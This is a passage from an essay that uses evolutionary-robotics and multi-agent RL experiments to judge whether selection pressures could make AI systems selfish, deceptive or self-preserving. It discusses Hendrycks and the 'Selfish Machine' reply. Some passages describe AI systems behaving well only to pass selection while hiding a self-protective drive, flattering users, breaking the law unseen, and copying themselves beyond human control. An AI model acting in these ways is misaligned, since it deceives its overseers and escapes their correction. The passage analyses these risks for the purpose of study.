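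In a follow-up, *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) studied how robots evolved to hide the location of food. The robots' lights revealed the most about its location in generation 16, and after that robots increasingly kept their lights off while feeding. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never emitted light near food, but 11.2% emitted it there more than half the time. Concealment stayed incomplete because its advantage shrank as it spread. When few robots emit light near food, the others are less attracted to blue light, so a robot that does emit it there loses little.

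People keep quiet about good fishing spots for a similar reason. But a human liar usually has some idea of what the listener believes and can lie about almost anything. These robots had about 30 connections, and they deceived only by turning a light on in some places and off in others.

### When robots share

Hamilton's rule for when animals help their relatives also predicts when simulated robots will share. Under the rule, helping should spread when relatedness times benefit exceeds cost (rb > c). Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) tested this in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, using groups of eight simulated robots that pushed food items to a white wall. A robot could keep the reward for an item or give it up, in which case the other seven split a reward.

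Suppose a robot can keep an item and gain 3 points, or share it and give the other robots 4 points in total. In a group with a relatedness (r) of 0.5, the benefit to the others weighted by relatedness (rb) is 0.5 × 4 = 2. This is less than the 3 points the robot would give up by sharing, so the robots should evolve to keep what they find. In a group of clones, r is 1, so rb is 4 and the robots should evolve to share.

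Waibel and colleagues combined five levels of relatedness (r) with five ratios of cost to benefit (c/b), and bred 20 populations for 500 generations under each combination. Sharing became common whenever r was greater than c/b and rare when it was smaller. When the two were equal, the average level of sharing stayed close to one half, where it had started. Biologists can seldom test the rule this exactly because it is very hard to measure how many offspring an animal gains or loses by helping.

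*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* reports a similar contrast in pairs of robots. The robots often helped when their partner was a clone. With random partners, they helped less often than chance would predict, so they actively avoided helping. At this stage of the study, the robots could not remember earlier encounters, so they could not have been returning favours.

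None of these robots had a human ancestor, and their genomes began as random numbers. So human evolution is not necessary for deceptive signals or for helping relatives, at least in these simple forms. But the robots themselves evolved over hundreds of generations, so the experiments can't show whether a system with no history of selection would behave the same way. If anything, the results support the evolutionary explanation of human behaviour, because a rule that biologists worked out for animals also held for these robots.

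### Aggression from reward alone

An agent trained only by reinforcement learning has no ancestors, because it is a single network that starts with random weights.

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained pairs of such agents with DQN, a method previously used to train agents to play Atari games. In a game called Gathering, an agent received a reward of 1 for each apple it collected, and apples grew back after a delay. Agents could also fire a beam. Two hits removed an agent from the game for a while, but hitting earned no reward. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often if apples grew back slowly or if hits removed a rival for a long time, and less often if apples were plentiful and hits had little effect.

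Removing a rival leaves more apples for the agent that remains. This benefit comes later, and more patient agents, which gave more weight to later rewards, were more aggressive. But when apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, being alone brought no advantage, and even the patient agents did not learn to fight.

Agents with larger networks were more aggressive in Gathering, where hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples. In a second game, Wolfpack, two agents chased prey and earned more if both were nearby when one caught it. Agents with larger networks hunted together more in this game, because coordinating is harder than hunting alone. In both games, greater capacity helped agents learn the more difficult strategy. This fits LeCun and Zador's view that intelligence helps an agent achieve its goals but does not make it want to dominate. It also shows that an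 agent can learn to attack without wanting to dominate.

Raphael Köster and colleagues used similar agents in 2022 to study norms. The agents foraged for berries, one kind of which was poisonous, but the harm came so late that they had trouble connecting it with the berry. The researchers made eating it taboo. An agent that broke the taboo became visibly marked, and others earned a reward for punishing it. This helped agents learn to avoid the poison. A second taboo, on a harmless berry, improved the group's results further, because it gave agents more practice at punishing. Human societies also forbid many harmless things, and those rules might be useful in the same way. But the researchers had supplied the motive to punish, which Byrnes found hard to explain in people.

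The behaviour in both studies resembles human behaviour only in limited ways. Leibo and colleagues point out that their agents have nothing inside them that directly corresponds to trust or concern for others, and that the model covers only cooperation "by habit". An agent that fires when apples are scarce shares one trigger and one response with people who fight over food, but people also fight over insults, or to avenge a brother, when they have nothing to gain. The shared trigger and response are enough for a human-like disposition in the sense used here, and this disposition arose without human text, evolution or a living body. This is weak evidence that richer dispositions, such as loyalty or ambition, could arise in the same way.

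### Hendrycks on competition

In all these experiments, researchers deliberately set up the competition. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that companies and armies are setting up a similar one without intending to. The argument rejects LeCun and Zador's premise that AI systems escape natural selection:

1. Natural selection acts on any population that meets three conditions, whatever its members are made of.
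2. AI systems meet these conditions, or soon will.
3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour. It favours altruism only in special circumstances, which are unlikely to hold between AI systems and people.
4. Competition weakens the safety measures that could counteract selection.
5. So the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

The three conditions are Lewontin's. AI development meets each of them to some extent:

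| Condition | How AI development meets it | Where the fit is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Variation: individuals differ | Companies build different models, and customers adapt them to different jobs | Many products run on copies of the same few models |
| Heredity: later individuals resemble the ones they came from | Developers reuse designs, data and training methods, and often start from an older model's weights | A new model can borrow from many older ones, including competitors' |
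| Differential fitness: some variants spread more than others | Companies run more copies of successful models, imitate them and retire the rest | A model may spread because of its price or its owner's marketing |

Heredity, the second premise, is the least secure. Hendrycks asks only that each generation resemble the one before. Lewontin, in his original 1970 version, required parents and offspring to resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. A popular model may have an unpopular successor, and then its success has little lasting effect. But models from the same company have a lot in common, so it is reasonable to grant the premise.

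The third premise depends on what "selfish" means. Hendrycks uses the word for behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. An AI system that takes over someone's job is often selfish in this sense. So is one that a company has built into its daily operations so thoroughly that it would be inconvenient to switch off. Such a system will probably outlast a rival that is easy to remove.

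This definition makes the premise easier to accept but weakens the conclusion. Spreadsheets took over the work of many clerks and are very hard to remove from an office, but nobody worries that they have desires. Hendrycks also predicts more alarming behaviour, such as deception and power-seeking. One of his examples is a company that replaces the instruction "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". An agent given the second instruction has more options, so it may make more money, and competitors may copy it. Bad behaviour could plausibly spread this way, provided the people choosing among agents care more about profit than about the law.

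### Dogs and wolves

In their reply, *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they say that a process can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest cases, individuals inherit their traits from one or two parents, changes are mostly small, and nobody plans which individuals will reproduce. In AI development, by contrast, ideas pass freely between companies, engineers redesign large parts at once, and people decide which systems to build and release.

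Boudry and Friederich think this last difference matters most, and compare AI development to domestication. Dogs vary, inherit traits and differ in how many puppies they have, so they meet all three conditions for natural selection. But people killed dogs that attacked them, or kept those dogs from breeding, and many breeds became gentle and obedient. Some breeders wanted fighting dogs and bred those instead. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using a broad definition of natural selection to argue that it applies to AI, and a narrower one, which covers only blind selection, to argue that it produces selfishness.

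The conclusion does not follow from the three conditions alone, as the robots with blue lights illustrate. When Floreano and colleagues bred unrelated robots from the best colonies rather than the best individuals, the lights helped the colony instead of misleading it. The researchers had changed only the rule for choosing parents, not the arena or the robots' design.

However, the deceptive robots were domesticated too. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and the researchers fully controlled the robots' reproduction. They bred from the robots that fed best, and deception evolved because it helped robots feed. Boudry and Friederich themselves say that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", and they can answer that developers will try to weed out deceitful systems. The outcome would then depend on whether developers notice the deceit.

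The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the general mathematics of selection, helps to show how much depends on this. It says that

change in the average of z = [Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)] / average of w

Here z is a trait, w is the number of successors a system has, and Δz is how much the trait changes between a system and its successors. Cov(w, z) measures how much systems with more of the trait tend to have more successors, and E means the average over all systems. Suppose half of all assistants flatter their users, so z is 1 for them and 0 for the rest. Flatterers average 1.2 successors each, and the others average 0.8. The first term is 0.1, so without any redesign the share of flatterers would rise from 50% to 60%. If engineers remove the habit from a quarter of the flatterers' successors, the second term is −0.15, and the share falls to 45%.

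Deliberate redesign can therefore outweigh selection, as Boudry and Friederich expect. But if engineers mistake flattery for friendliness and leave it in, only selection remains, and flattery spreads. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". Pug breeders, for example, chose flat faces and got dogs that struggle to breathe.

Boudry and Friederich offer aviation as evidence that competition can make a technology safer. Airlines compete fiercely, and one with a poor safety record loses customers. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed Pan Am's weak security, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. The comparison is encouraging for AI failures that, like plane crashes, everybody sees and investigators can trace, but less so for harmful behavior that customers enjoy. Heylighen agrees with Boudry and Friederich that selection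 for usefulness makes AI submissive, but fears that a submissive chatbot will confirm the unrealistic beliefs of vulnerable people and make them more extreme.

Hendrycks could also point out that a clever system might behave well only to pass selection. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system must already be selfish, so this cannot explain how selection made it selfish. That is a fair criticism of an argument based only on selection. But human text or the pursuit of goals might give a system a tendency to protect itself, and selection would not remove that tendency as long as the system hid it.

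In an essay that is also called *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry notes that thousands of years of breeding have not rid dogs of all their wolf instincts. Dogs still bite and resist going to the vet, and cattle still struggle at slaughter. He thinks AI systems should not have even a hint of an instinct for self-preservation. An AI system trained from random weights by reward alone does not start with any such instinct. A language model is a less favourable case, because its developers start with a network that has already learned to imitate people, including people who do not want to die.

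### Systems that copy themselves

Boudry and Friederich make one large exception. When a domestic animal goes feral and chooses its own mates, blind selection takes over again. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could evolve a drive to survive and dominate if they copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing power over many generations. But an intelligent system might plan its own changes, in which case its evolution would not be blind even without human supervision.

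In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued that current trends may soon produce AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. According to *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* (The Brighter Side of News), they consider selfish behaviour the default in an ecosystem.

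One example is Tierra, a digital world that the biologist Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago. Short programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and nobody gave them a goal beyond that. Parasites soon appeared. These shorter programs had lost the instructions for copying and used their neighbours' instead. Tierra shows that exploitation can evolve in software without human text, a body or anyone selecting for it. But Ray wrote the first program to copy itself, and the behaviour of a parasite a few dozen instructions long only distantly resembles human selfishness.

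The three researchers also doubt that partial control would be enough. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they argue that a system need not be very intelligent to be dangerous, since even the simple rabies virus manipulates the mammals it infects. If controls on AI reproduction sometimes fail, the systems that get past them multiply, just as bacteria that survive an antibiotic do. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* reports that the researchers therefore want AI reproduction to stay under absolute and centralised human control. This would be hard to achieve, because anyone can already download and copy the weights of open models. For now, people usually do that copying, so the process is closer to breeding than to evolution in an ecosystem.

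Boudry says in *What Does AI Want?* that the paper disputes his and Friederich's argument, and that he replied with a commentary in the same journal. The commentary's title describes AI as "domesticated, not feral" and "not yet" a Darwinian threat. Both sides agree that unsupervised reproduction would be dangerous, but disagree mainly about how close it is. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) suggests that the change could be gradual. Under this theory, earlier systems would help design later ones, while people, at least at first, would still decide which systems get computing power. AI systems could then inherit many traits that no human chose, even while people control which systems reproduce.

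Even in an ecosystem, selection might not favour pure selfishness. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models populations of people and AI systems that affect each other's growth. An AI system that helps people reproduces less in the short term, but it strengthens people's capacity to support AI systems. Selection in the model favours the behaviour that gives the greatest long-run growth across good and bad times, which can be a mixture of aligned and self-directed behaviour. Similarly, a desert plant gives up some growth in a wet year if only some of its seeds sprout, but a drought then cannot kill all its offspring.

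No AI system in the model has to care about people or decide to cooperate. Mutual benefit alone does not make selection favour alignment, because a system that does nothing for people may also profit from what others do for them. If the benefits are too poorly targeted, selection in the model favours no alignment at all, even among AI systems that cannot recover from a disaster on their own.
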